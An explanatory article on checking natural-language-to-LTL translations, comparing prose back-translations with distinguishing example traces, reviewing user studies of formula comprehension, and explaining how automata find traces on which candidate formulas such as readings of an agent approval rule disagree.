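# Showing reviewers example traces on which candidate formulas disagree, instead of prose paraphrases

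## What is a reviewer of a machine-written rule being asked to judge?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must hold over time, for instance that a bad event never happens or that one event happens only after another. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Engineers still use it for that, roboticists use it for planning, and some recent software uses close relatives of it to enforce rules on AI agents. A rule in LTL is a formula, which a computer can check against a system's behaviour without further human help.

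A rule usually starts as an English sentence, which a person or a machine must turn into a formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an industry that still relies mostly on experts to translate by hand, which is slow and error-prone, partly because English leaves timing implicit in words such as "unless". Language models can now write the first draft, but someone must still decide whether the formula matches what the person meant. The usual aid is to turn the formula back into prose. A less familiar one is to show the person example runs on which several plausible formulas disagree, and to ask which runs the rule should allow.

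No later step repeats the reviewer's decision. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misread LTL, points out that if a user misunderstands a property, the tool will still check or generate the behaviour it describes, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour.

AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools on a user's behalf, are a new source of such rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agent "skills", reusable bundles of instructions and tools whose documentation states rules in plain prose, such as that destructive actions need confirmation. The system compiles this prose into policies and checks the agent's tool calls against them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule from a retail benchmark that requires a customer-service agent to confirm the user's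 identity, by email or by name and zip code, before proceeding with any task. The paper reports that frontier language models can translate English rules into its formal notation. The formula it prints for the identity rule covers only the email lookup and guards only the tool that fetches order details. That may well be a simplification for illustration, but in a deployed system a reviewer would have to notice the gap and decide whether it mattered.

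Better translators will not make the reviewer redundant. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues consider a request for a pattern that matches the countries of "North America". There is no canonical answer to whether the Caribbean counts, so even a perfect language model could only guess what the person wants.

### Traces, and the formulas that accept them

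LTL describes one run of a system as a trace, a sequence of states that each list which atomic propositions are true at that moment. An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact that a formula can mention, such as "the agent sends a message now". In standard LTL a trace never ends, so people draw a lasso, which is a finite beginning followed by a segment that repeats forever. Greenman and colleagues used a simple lasso in their surveys, with four states and then a fifth that loops.

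They also used a panel of coloured lights, which works well for introducing the operators. In the examples below, {red} is a state in which only the red light is on, {} is a state in which every light is off, and the last state repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X red ("next") | Red is on in the next state | {} {red} {} | {red} {} |
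| F red ("eventually") | Red is on now or in some later state | {} {} {red} | {blue} {} |
| G red ("always") | Red is on now and in every later state | {red} {red, blue} | {red} {} {red} |
| red U blue ("until") | Blue comes on at some point, and red is on in every state before that | {red} {red} {blue} | {red} {red} |
| red W blue ("weak until") | As for U, except that blue may stay off if red stays on forever | {red} {red} | {red} {} {blue} |

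The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") have their usual logical meanings. A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first state.

The exact definitions use suffixes. Let T≫k be the trace T without its first k states. Then T satisfies X φ if T≫1 satisfies φ. It satisfies F φ if T≫k satisfies φ for some k, and G φ if T≫k satisfies φ for every k. It satisfies φ U ψ if, for some k, T≫k satisfies ψ and T≫j satisfies φ for every j smaller than k. The weak version, φ W ψ, is defined as G φ ∨ (φ U ψ).

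Anyone who reads U as the English word "until" can misunderstand φ U ψ in two ways. The formula is false if ψ never becomes true, however long φ holds. And φ can continue to hold after ψ becomes true. If I tell you that a robot's motor runs until the robot reaches its destination, you will assume that the motor then stops, but the corresponding formula allows it to keep running.

The set of all traces that satisfy a formula φ is its language, L(φ). Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent when L(φ) = L(ψ), even if they are written differently. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts a language model's formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the human-made one. To measure how consistently a model repeats itself, the paper uses a much stricter test, under which two formulas match only if they are identical apart from the names of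 the propositions and some parentheses. A reviewer should care about equivalence, so the way a formula is written doesn't matter if it accepts the right traces.

Agent sessions and robot missions end, so rules about them can be written in LTLf, which is LTL interpreted over finite traces. The symbols are the same, and all the differences come from the trace having a last state. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines X φ to require a next state, so X φ is false in the last state whatever φ is. F φ and ψ U φ both require φ to hold by the last state. These differences can change a rule's meaning considerably. Over infinite traces, G F red requires the red light to be on infinitely often, but over a finite trace it only requires the light to be on in the last state.

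### One sentence, three formulas

At least three formulas are reasonable translations of the rule "the agent must not send a message until the user has approved", even though the rule sounds clear. In these formulas, the proposition *send* means that the agent sends a message now, and *approve* means that the user approves now.

- **Reading A:** ¬send W approve. No message goes out before the user's first approval. If the user never approves, the agent never sends.
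- **Reading B:** ¬send U approve. No message goes out before the user's first approval, and the user does approve at some point.
- **Reading C:** (¬send W approve) ∧ G(send → X(¬send W approve)). No message goes out before the user's first approval, and after each message the agent must wait for a fresh approval before it sends another.

Reading A is the textbook translation. In *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for rules that engineers often write, "S precedes P" becomes ¬P W S, which is reading A with *approve* for S and *send* for P. According to a companion page, *Precedence Property Pattern*, each occurrence of the later event does not need its own enabling event. So under reading A, a single approval covers every message the agent sends later. The page's stock example is a system that grants a resource only in response to a request. I suspect many people who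 asked for that would be surprised that one request allows any number of grants.

The catalogue also lists other ways to write W, which show that formulas can look different but mean the same thing. Reading A is equivalent to G ¬send ∨ (¬send U approve), and also to F send → (¬send U approve), which means that if the agent ever sends, approval comes first. A translator could return any of these and be equally right or wrong.

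Reading B differs from reading A by one letter, which adds F approve, the requirement that approval eventually comes. The agent cannot ensure this, because the user decides whether to approve. A monitor enforcing B would therefore report a violation in any session where the user approves nothing, even if the agent sent nothing and arguably behaved perfectly. Blocking a tool call would not prevent the violation either. In the system Li and colleagues built, a failed precondition blocks the pending call, but an obligation that depends on a later step is judged only when the run ends.

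Reading C needs both halves because the one that begins with G takes effect only after a message has been sent. Without the first half, the agent could send its first message unapproved. Approvals do not accumulate under C, so if the user approves twice in a row, the agent may send only one message before it has to wait again. The English sentence also leaves open whether the person wanted this.

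Roy and Huang use a similar rule for a delivery robot, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which means that a delivery follows every pickup, with no other pickup in between. U is correct there because a robot that picks something up and never delivers it has failed. If U replaced W in reading C, the user would have to approve again after every message, including the last one. If the traces are finite, C as written above also rejects any session that ends with a message, even if the user approved that message, because there is no next state and X therefore fails. A "weak next" operator, which holds automatically in the last state, fixes this. A reviewer who works from the symbols has to know how U differs from W and how each kind of "next" behaves at the end of a finite trace.

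Linguists have studied "until" closely, but their findings do not settle whether the English sentence leaves the choice open. *Until's Janus head* (Zeijlstra and Iatridou, 2019) discusses sentences such as "She didn't leave until 5pm", which implies that she did leave, an inference the speaker cannot take back. By analogy, "the agent didn't send until the user approved" implies that the agent did send. But this inference is about the sending, whereas B adds a requirement about the approving, and nobody would take "must not send until" as an order to send something. The choice between A and C depends on whether the rule covers a single occasion or every occasion of that type. English sentences about what someone does or must do often allow both readings, and "a message" can mean the first message or each message. A person who has just written the rule may not have considered which they meant.

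The overlap between the three languages makes the reviewer's problem worse. Every trace that satisfies B or C also satisfies A, while B and C overlap without either containing the other. All three accept a run in which the user approves and the agent then sends one message, and reject a run in which the agent sends a message and no approval ever comes. These cases come to mind first, but trying a formula on them won't show a reviewer which reading it encodes. All three also accept approval and a message in the same state, so a person who wants approval to come strictly earlier needs a different formula.

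### Comparing sentences or judging runs

A, B and C are candidate formulas, meaning they might express the rule the person has in mind. A reviewer who has to choose among them, or approve the only one the translator returned, can have either of two quite different jobs.

The reviewer's familiar job is to compare the original rule with a back-translation, which restates the formula in ordinary prose, and decide whether the two mean the same thing. A careful back-translation can separate the three readings. The glosses in the list above are back-translations, and a reader who sees "and the user does approve at some point" can object that nobody asked for that. But a back-translation can also be loose. "The agent does not send a message until the user approves" is fluent and a fair rendering of A, B and C, so it looks like a perfect match for the original rule whichever formula it came from.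 This job therefore depends on the prose including the details that matter, and on the reviewer noticing when a clause is missing or extra. How often people manage that, and how often they manage with the bare formula, are questions for experiments.

The other job is to judge a trace rather than a formula or its paraphrase. The reviewer sees, say, a session in which the user approves once and the agent then sends a message, and decides whether the rule should allow it. The answer, accept or reject, is the trace's label. The computer has already checked which candidates accept the trace, so the label counts against any candidate that disagrees with it.

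A reviewer who labels a trace judges whether the run is acceptable under the rule they have in mind, which a computer cannot look up. Greenman and colleagues set a different exercise in their surveys, giving people a formula and a trace and asking whether the trace satisfies the formula. The semantics of LTL determine that answer, so a computer can supply it at once. Since labels depend on what the reviewer intends, Roy and Huang model the reviewer as a teacher who knows the intended behaviour but may be unable to write it in logic. They do not ask the teacher whether a finished formula is exactly right, because they think people without training in logic cannot be expected to judge that. It is a strong assumption that the teacher knows the intended behaviour when the rule's author has never thought about second messages, although an unfamiliar trace may prompt the author to consider them.

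Most traces would waste the reviewer's time. Every reading accepts the approve-then-send session, for example, so labeling it does not help choose between readings. The useful traces are distinguishing traces. A trace distinguishes two candidate formulas φ and ψ if one accepts it and the other rejects it, that is, if it belongs to exactly one of the languages L(φ) and L(ψ). Equivalent formulas differ only in style, so they have no distinguishing trace. Any two formulas that are not equivalent have at least one.

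In Roy and Huang's delivery robot example, the leading candidate at one point in a run of their method is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires some delivery after every pickup. The rival is the formula with U that forbids a second pickup before the delivery. In English, both might read "the robot delivers what it picks up". The method presents the trace {pickup} {pickup} {deliver}. The leading candidate accepts this trace because a delivery follows both pickups, while the rival rejects it. The simulated user wants a delivery between any two pickups and so rejects the trace, which eliminates the leading candidate.

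## How well do people judge formulas and prose paraphrases of them?

Showing reviewers traces is worth the effort only if reviewers often make mistakes without them. For temporal logic, the experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) comes closest to testing this. In it, 62 people saw the same kind of specification as a formula and in English. They did badly with both, but the English was very literal, and the question was harder than the one a reviewer of a translated rule has to answer.

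### Predicting what a specification allows

Siu and colleagues wanted to test the common claim that temporal logic is "interpretable" and so helps people check what an autonomous system will do. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Their own experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for quantities such as speed and position. Its operators carry time limits, so G[0,10] (speed < 2) means that the speed stays below 2 for the next ten time units. Each participant saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification for the blue team's plans. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red agents, which never moved. The participant then chose one of three answers:

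- The specification is valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still lets blue lose.

The specification came as a raw formula, a decision tree, or an English text that replaced each symbol with words, put each proposition on its own line and indented the nested parts. Participants first read the rules and an explanation of the notation, and did practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60, and earned a fixed fee plus 67 cents for every right answer. Most were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from formal methods groups, and 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with the field.

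The average participant got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50% on average, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

The format, length and nesting of the specification made no significant difference to accuracy. When asked afterwards, participants tended to prefer the English text, so people's preferences may be a poor guide to which format helps them. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored modestly higher (rank correlation 0.28).

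Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer of the message rule could make the same mistake by imagining a session in which the user approves and the agent then sends, seeing that the formula accepts it, and approving the formula.

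Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help identify these errors in practice. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and not significantly less so when they were wrong.

The 45% figure is weaker evidence about back-translation than it appears to be. The English text was a symbol-by-symbol rendering, and a language model asked to explain a formula would write something more fluent, so the experiment didn't test whether fluent prose helps. The lack of a significant difference between the three formats also doesn't prove that they were equally good.

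Second, participants had to predict whether a specification guaranteed a win, which meant considering every plan it allowed on a particular grid, rather than compare the specification with a stated rule. Someone could understand every line of the English and still overlook a losing plan. Siu and colleagues decline to link their results directly to how well people would validate real robots.

The experiment does support the claim that putting a formula into words isn't enough to make people good at seeing what it permits. Siu and colleagues propose two remedies that resemble the method covered here, though they tested neither. One is to show several specifications and ask which is valid, to counter people's inclination to say yes when shown only one. The other is to show example executions alongside the specification.

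### Misreading the operators

The capture-the-flag task requires people both to understand the formula and to work out its consequences. Greenman and colleagues isolated understanding in their 2022 study by using very short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

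The researchers first had 90 students on a logic course write questions for one another through a system called Quizius, to find difficulties that experts would not think of. They then put the most revealing questions, and new ones about traces, to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Two people sorted the wrong answers to the translation tasks into named misconceptions, and agreed closely when they compared their labels on a sample.

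*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to finite traces and to beginners. The finite-trace surveys went to two years of students at a British university and to researchers connected with a symposium on LTLf. The beginners were students in an American embedded systems course, who took one survey after only reading about LTL and another after a lecture.

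The table shows the share of wrong answers. The questions varied between groups, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula | Matching traces to formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: 57 logic students | 23% | 47% | about 12% |
| 2022: 29 researchers | 15% | 28% | about 3% |
| 2022: 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% | about 14% |
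| 2024: 22 British students, first year of the study | 16% | 21% | 2% |
| 2024: 18 British students, second year | 16% | 25% | 3% |
| 2024: 24 symposium researchers | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| 2024: 31 American students before a lecture | 48% | 66% | 27% |
| 2024: 24 American students after a lecture | 39% | 63% | 20% |

The 2022 trace figures are approximate because they come from dividing the number of classified errors by the number of answers. They are too low if some wrong answers fitted no category.

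Several of the misconceptions are relevant to the message rule. One, which Greenman and colleagues call "weak U", is reading U as W and so forgetting that the second condition must eventually hold. This is exactly the difference between readings B and A. In the 2022 study, weak U accounts for 29 of the 64 classified errors that the 57 students made on traces, and it appears in 26 of their English descriptions. It also appears in two of the researchers' answers on each of these tasks.

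"Exclusive U" is the belief that the first condition must stop holding once the second begins, as in the example of the robot's motor. "Implicit G" covers the related errors of reading an "always" into a formula that has none and leaving one out when writing a formula. For instance, red → X X X red is checked only at the first state, but many people described it as a rule that applies whenever the red light is on. When the students wrote formulas, a missing "always" was their most common error.

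The 2024 study added further categories. Some beginners thought that X X X blue keeps the blue light on for the next three states, when it only constrains the third state from now. Experts made a subtler mistake when they wrote "red is on exactly once" as F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires a state where red is on and then stays off, but allows red to be on earlier too. The finite-trace errors are unlikely to come from forgetting the definitions, because the survey form, Brown University's *LTLf*, prints the meaning of each temporal operator at the start of every part.

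Siu and colleagues read the 2022 study as showing that people tended to do well when translating from LTL to English, which matches the paper's own statement: "In general, subjects did well at this task." If people with some training can usually translate a short formula into correct English, then English can express the formula's meaning, and the problem isn't prose itself.

People who had studied or used LTL still got between 15% and 24% of the answers wrong on short formulas. The beginners in 2024 got between 39% and 48% wrong. Some correct-looking answers may also hide a misunderstanding. Greenman and colleagues point out that a person can translate red U green as "Red is on until Green is on" without revealing what they think "until" means. They added the trace questions partly to catch such misunderstandings.

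More importantly, the people in this task wrote the paraphrase, whereas a reviewer who receives a back-translation reads someone else's and compares it with a rule. How well someone can read or describe a formula doesn't determine whether they will notice a clause missing from a description.

The tasks in the table differ too much for its last column to show that traces are easier than prose. A trace question had two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time, whereas an English description had to be entirely correct. The participants also judged whether a trace fitted a formula, not whether a rule should allow it. Traces do not remove the tendency to say yes, either. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs that people had more trouble recognising a trace that violates a formula than one that satisfies it.

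A good interface can evidently make up for a lot of missing training. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) studies software that answers questions about an artificial agent's behaviour. Participants with no background in logic built and interpreted LTLf queries through a purpose-made interface. The paper reports that they did remarkably well overall, although some misunderstood the constraints on the agent's trace and mostly ignored them.

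### Fluent paraphrases written by language models

A fluent back-translation can fail because the model describes the formula wrongly, or because the reader misses how a correctly described formula differs from the intended rule. Recent work covers the first problem much more than the second.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of prose. Its system translates a requirement into STL, translates the formula back into ordinary English, and shows the user only the English. The user accepts it or types a correction, and the cycle can repeat up to ten times. In one example, the requirement says that a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula uses F where it should use G, so its back-translation reads "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds." A moderately careful reader will see the problem,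 and one correction fixes it.

Ye and Yin report that language models judging formulas from their back-translations agreed with expert labels in 398 of 400 cases. This figure doesn't measure how often a person would spot an error. Models that compared the requirement directly with the formula agreed with the experts in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases. However, each direct comparison used one model and the back-translation setup used three, so the prose may not account for the whole difference. Experts also checked 634 formulas that the full system had accepted and judged 629 of them correct. These results suggest that a current model can describe an STL formula accurately enough for another model to catch most errors.

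A separate test with human participants paired 40 requirements with seven translation models of very different quality. Of the 280 sessions, 202 ended with the participant accepting a formula's back-translation. Within ten rounds, participants accepted only 7.5% of the weakest model's attempts but all of those from one of the stronger models. This difference is evidence that people can reject bad formulas by reading prose alone.

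A participant may accept a formula because they overlooked a subtle error, so acceptance doesn't show that the formula is correct. In one of Ye and Yin's examples, a weak model left out most of a requirement, which is easy to notice. A strong model is probably more likely to leave a small discrepancy that a reader might miss. We would therefore expect high acceptance rates for strong models whether or not people catch small errors. Ye and Yin's wider dataset would be good for testing whether they do, because it contains 402 sets of cases that hold the requirement fixed and vary the formula in one respect.

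The best evidence on whether readers catch small errors comes from outside temporal logic. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a function's result must meet. Each programmer judged ten cases, each with a working function, a description of its purpose and an assertion written by a language model. Most cases also included an English comment explaining the assertion. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others left out a condition, added one, or did both.

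The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments did not significantly improve their accuracy, even when the comments matched the assertion exactly. The programmers did worse with comments that left out a condition than with exact ones, but were more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

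One function in the study returns the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion about it looks plausible but requires duplicates in the result when the first list contains them. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion recognised that it was wrong. Ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud as they judged a selection of the assertions. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through a failing example, but most often to confirm what they already suspected. This suggests that people find counterexamples useful but don't look for them when a statement seems fine.

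This is the closest parallel to a reviewer reading a model's account of a formula, and it is discouraging. The parallel is inexact because the assertions concerned a function's result, not events over time, and the programmers could see the code throughout. A reviewer who sees only a back-translation might read it more carefully, or might have less information for catching errors. The result about incomplete comments is also only moderately strong (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

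Some evidence favors plain-language explanations. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a study in which software practitioners read requirements that a system had derived from legal texts. After they saw plain-language explanations, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and the rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. The work on overconfidence gives us reason to distrust the self-ratings, but the increase in concerns suggests that the explanations made people more critical rather than merely reassuring them. Some of the gain could come from having a second look at the same requirement, and the study did not involve formulas.

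### Paraphrases that repeat the ambiguity

A paraphrase can be accurate and still be useless for choosing between two readings, as "the agent does not send a message until the user approves" was for the message rule. Fixed templates can easily produce such paraphrases. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses the template "φ holds until ψ holds" for φ U ψ, which turns reading B into almost exactly the message-rule paraphrase above.

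Checking the paraphrase automatically may not catch ambiguity. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to score back-translations and shows the user a formula only if its score is good enough. In one accepted LTL example, with an overall score of 95, the back-translation says that if prop_1 eventually happens, then prop_2 does not happen "from now on". Here "now" could mean the start of the trace or the moment when prop_1 happens. If prop_2 happens first, prop_1 happens next, and neither happens again, the first reading rejects the trace and the second accepts it. If the original sentence was equally vague, the back-translation could match it perfectly without showing which reading was intended.

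The risk is probably greater when the model that writes the explanation can see the original sentence, because it can then borrow the sentence's wording. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* asks models for explanations that link each part of the requirement to a part of the formula. That may help a reviewer spot an omission, but it also makes it easy for the model to repeat "until" without explaining it. Ye and Yin instead derive the back-translation from the formula, and require details such as thresholds and time limits to come from there. This guards against the model describing what the user probably meant rather than what the formula means, but the wording can still be ambiguous.

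A more careful paraphrase can fix these examples. For reading B, the writer only has to add that the user must approve at some point. Reading A is harder because it surprisingly permits one approval to cover every later message. No symbol in the formula expresses this, so a writer describing the formula clause by clause has no reason to mention it. To include it, the writer would have to anticipate that the reader might expect a fresh approval each time.

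People who describe formulas make similar omissions. In the 2022 study by Greenman and colleagues, one formula required every red state to be followed by a state without red and then a state with red. Several people described this as red blinking forever, but a trace in which red never comes on also satisfies the formula. The researchers suspected a form of confirmation bias and thought that asking for one satisfying and one violating trace might have prevented the error. Their 2024 study gives a finite-trace example, red ∧ ¬X blue. Some people wrote that the first state must be red and the second must not be blue. This implies that there is a second state, but the formula also accepts a trace that ends after a red first state.

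Even a perfect paraphrase only lets the reviewer compare the formula with the sentence they wrote, which may be incomplete. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) reports that people often left out parts of what they intended when they described arrangements of objects in ordinary language, but also notes that matching such descriptions to formal specifications is partly subjective. If whoever wrote the message rule never thought about second messages, neither the rule nor a faithful paraphrase is likely to mention them.

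The claim that non-experts misjudge paraphrases of temporal logic is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would have untrained people read fluent paraphrases of formulas known to be right or wrong, and count how many wrong formulas they approved. Siu and colleagues tested literal English on a harder task, Greenman and colleagues had people write descriptions, and Kaufman, Murali and colleagues studied program assertions. Ye and Yin's participants rejected many bad formulas after reading prose. The evidence does justify a narrower worry that when a paraphrase is fluent and the remaining error is small, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the formula is right, even if the reviewer is confident.

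## How does a computer find a behaviour on which two formulas disagree?

A computer can easily check whether a given trace distinguishes two formulas, but finding such a trace is harder. There are infinitely many traces, and the formulas may agree on nearly all of them, so random testing can miss the exceptions. In Roy and Huang's simulated environments, 135 runs stopped early with a wrong formula. Comparing each formula with the intended rule on 60 random executions exposed only 3 of them. The formulas that a longer test missed disagreed with the intended rule on an estimated 0.2% of random executions or fewer. Because temporal logic has exact semantics, a computer can instead construct a single description of all the traces on which two formulas disagree, then either take a trace from it or prove that there are none.

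The idea of searching for cases where two formulas disagree comes from research on access-control policies, the rules that determine who may do what with which resource. Prasad and colleagues credit a line of work that includes a 2005 paper by Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*. Someone who edits a policy wants to know which requests will now get a different answer, and comparing the two texts won't reveal that. *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery*, by Danas, Nelson and colleagues, gives the example of two firewall policies, which differ on the packets that one drops and the other accepts. In temporal logic, the two formulas are rival readings of a sentence, and they differ on sequences of states. These sequences can be arbitrarily long, so the computer needs a finite way to represent them.

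### The difference automaton

A deterministic finite automaton is a diagram that sorts finite traces into accepted and rejected ones. It has a finite number of nodes, which textbooks call states, including one start node. Each node has exactly one outgoing arrow for each possible state of the trace. With two propositions, a state can contain neither, either or both, so each node has four outgoing arrows. To check a trace, you start at the start node and follow the matching arrow for each state in turn. The trace is accepted if you finish on an accepting node. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

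Each of the three readings of the message rule needs only three nodes. In *waiting*, the agent may not send until the user approves. In *cleared*, it may send. In *broken*, it has already violated the rule.

| Current node | Next state of the trace | Next node under A and B | Next node under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | {} | waiting | waiting |
| waiting | {approve} | cleared | cleared |
| waiting | {send} | broken | broken |
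| waiting | {approve, send} | cleared | waiting |
| cleared | {} or {approve} | cleared | cleared |
| cleared | {send} or {approve, send} | cleared | waiting |
| broken | any state | broken | broken |

A and B have the same arrows but different accepting nodes. A accepts traces that finish in *waiting* or *cleared*, but B accepts only those that finish in *cleared*, because it requires an approval. C has the same accepting nodes as A, but under C each message uses up the clearance. The column for C assumes the "weak next" operator, so a session may end with a message.

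Given two formulas φ and ψ, the computer finds a distinguishing trace as follows:

1. It translates φ and ψ into automata.
2. It forms their product, in which each node is a pair made of one node from each automaton. Each state of the trace moves both members of the pair.
3. It marks a pair as accepting if exactly one of its members is accepting. The result is the difference automaton, whose language is (L(φ) \ L(ψ)) ∪ (L(ψ) \ L(φ)), where the backslash means "without".
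4. It tests this language for emptiness by searching for an accepting pair that it can reach from the starting pair. There are finitely many pairs, so the search must end.
5. If it reaches an accepting pair, the states along the path form a distinguishing trace. If there is no such pair, the formulas are equivalent.

An empty result proves that the two formulas agree on every trace, however long. For example, the computer would find no accepting pair for the alternative ways of writing reading A, so it could treat them as one candidate.

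To compare A with C, the search starts at (waiting, waiting), where each pair lists A's node first. The state {approve} leads to (cleared, cleared). The state {send} then leads to (cleared, waiting), and a second {send} leads to (cleared, broken). Only A's node is accepting there, so {approve} {send} {send} distinguishes the two readings.

The trace {approve, send} {send} is shorter and also distinguishes the formulas, but the reviewer must imagine an approval and a message at the same moment. If someone had written C with the ordinary "next" operator, the single state {approve, send} would be enough to distinguish the formulas, so the search can also expose an unsuspected mistake about the end of a trace.

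### Lassos for infinite traces

An infinite trace has no last state, so an automaton for LTL needs a different test for acceptance. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some path for that trace visits accepting nodes infinitely often. A trace can have several paths because a node can have more than one arrow for the same state. Some formulas require an automaton with such nodes. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton captures F G red, which requires the red light to stay on forever from some point.

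When a trace has several possible paths through an automaton, one failed path doesn't show that the automaton rejects the trace. So the computer can't find a trace that ψ rejects by looking for a path that misses ψ's accepting nodes. Instead, it usually translates ¬ψ into its own automaton and looks for a trace that both φ and ¬ψ accept. It then does the same for ψ and ¬φ. If neither search finds a trace, the formulas are equivalent.

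The search succeeds when it finds a reachable cycle that passes through accepting nodes of both automata. The path to the cycle, followed by the cycle itself, is called a lasso. So if two LTL formulas disagree at all, they disagree on some lasso, and a reviewer never has to judge an infinite trace that lacks a finite description.

*Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes Spot as a mature open-source library for LTL and automata over infinite traces. Prasad and colleagues used it to generate the traces for their LTL study. According to *From Spot 2.0 to Spot 2.10* (2022), the winners of both LTL tracks in a 2019 verification contest used Spot to translate formulas into automata. Spot can also convert LTLf formulas to LTL, so tools for infinite traces can work on finite ones.

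In Spot's notation, semicolons separate the states of a lasso and the word "cycle" marks the repeating segment. For example, "a; b; cycle{a & b}" means a, then b, then both forever. Each entry is a Boolean condition, so the first entry requires a but allows b to be true or false. An interface for reviewers would have to choose a value for b or make clear that it doesn't matter.

Spot's exclusive_word function looks for a trace accepted by only one of two automata. A developer explains in *Kripke, twa_product and twa_graph*, a discussion on Spot's mailing list, that the function has to complement at least one of them, and perhaps both. The complement of an automaton accepts exactly the traces that the original rejects. Spot cannot construct complements piece by piece as a search needs them, so it must first build at least one automaton in full. If the computer still has the original formulas,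 it can avoid this by negating a formula before translating it.

These methods can be very slow in the worst case. A Büchi automaton may have exponentially more nodes than the LTL formula has symbols, and a deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula may be doubly exponential in the formula's size. Taking the product of two automata then multiplies their sizes. Deciding equivalence is PSPACE-complete for both logics, so it needs only polynomial memory, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. Short formulas usually don't come near these limits.

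### Two traces for the approval rule

Two lassos are enough to separate the three readings of the message rule. In T1, nothing ever happens. In T2, the user approves, the agent sends two messages in a row, and nothing happens after that.

| Trace | A: ¬send W approve | B: ¬send U approve | C: (¬send W approve) ∧ G(send → X(¬send W approve)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: {} forever | accepts | rejects | accepts |
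| T2: {approve} {send} {send}, then {} forever | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The definitions of the operators confirm each verdict. For T1:

- **A accepts.** The agent sends nothing in any state, so G ¬send holds, which is one of the two ways to satisfy W.
- **B rejects.** The U operator requires *approve* to be true in some state, and it never is.
- **C accepts.** Its first half is A, which holds. Its second half applies only to states in which the agent sends something. There are none, so the implication is true in every state and G holds.

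For T2, number the states from 0, so that the approval is in state 0 and the messages are in states 1 and 2:

- **A accepts.** Although G ¬send fails, ¬send U approve holds, because *approve* is true in state 0 and there is no earlier state in which the agent could have sent a message.
- **B accepts** for the same reason.
- **C rejects.** Its first half holds, but the message in state 1 requires ¬send W approve to hold from state 2 onwards. The agent sends another message in state 2, so G ¬send fails there. There is no approval in state 2 or later, so ¬send U approve fails as well.

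The reviewer decides from T1 whether an idle session breaks the rule, and from T2 whether one approval covers two messages. They can answer both questions without knowing how U differs from W. The computer found these questions by comparing the formulas, whereas a person writing test cases would have had to think of them.

### Searching one state at a time

Most searches need only a small part of the difference automaton. Roy and Huang avoid building the whole automaton in advance by using formula progression, which takes a formula and one state of a trace and computes what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

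The rules follow the meanings of the operators. A proposition becomes true or false depending on whether the state contains it. X φ becomes φ, together with the requirement that another state exists. For φ U ψ, there are two ways to succeed. Either the trace satisfies ψ from this state on, or it satisfies φ from this state on and φ U ψ from the next. The rule is:

prog(φ U ψ, s) = prog(ψ, s) ∨ (prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ))

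The formula prog(φ, s) is what remains of φ after the state s. Each remaining formula also has an end value, its verdict if the trace stops there. An outstanding F, U or X fails because something it requires has not happened, while an outstanding G succeeds because nothing can violate it any more.

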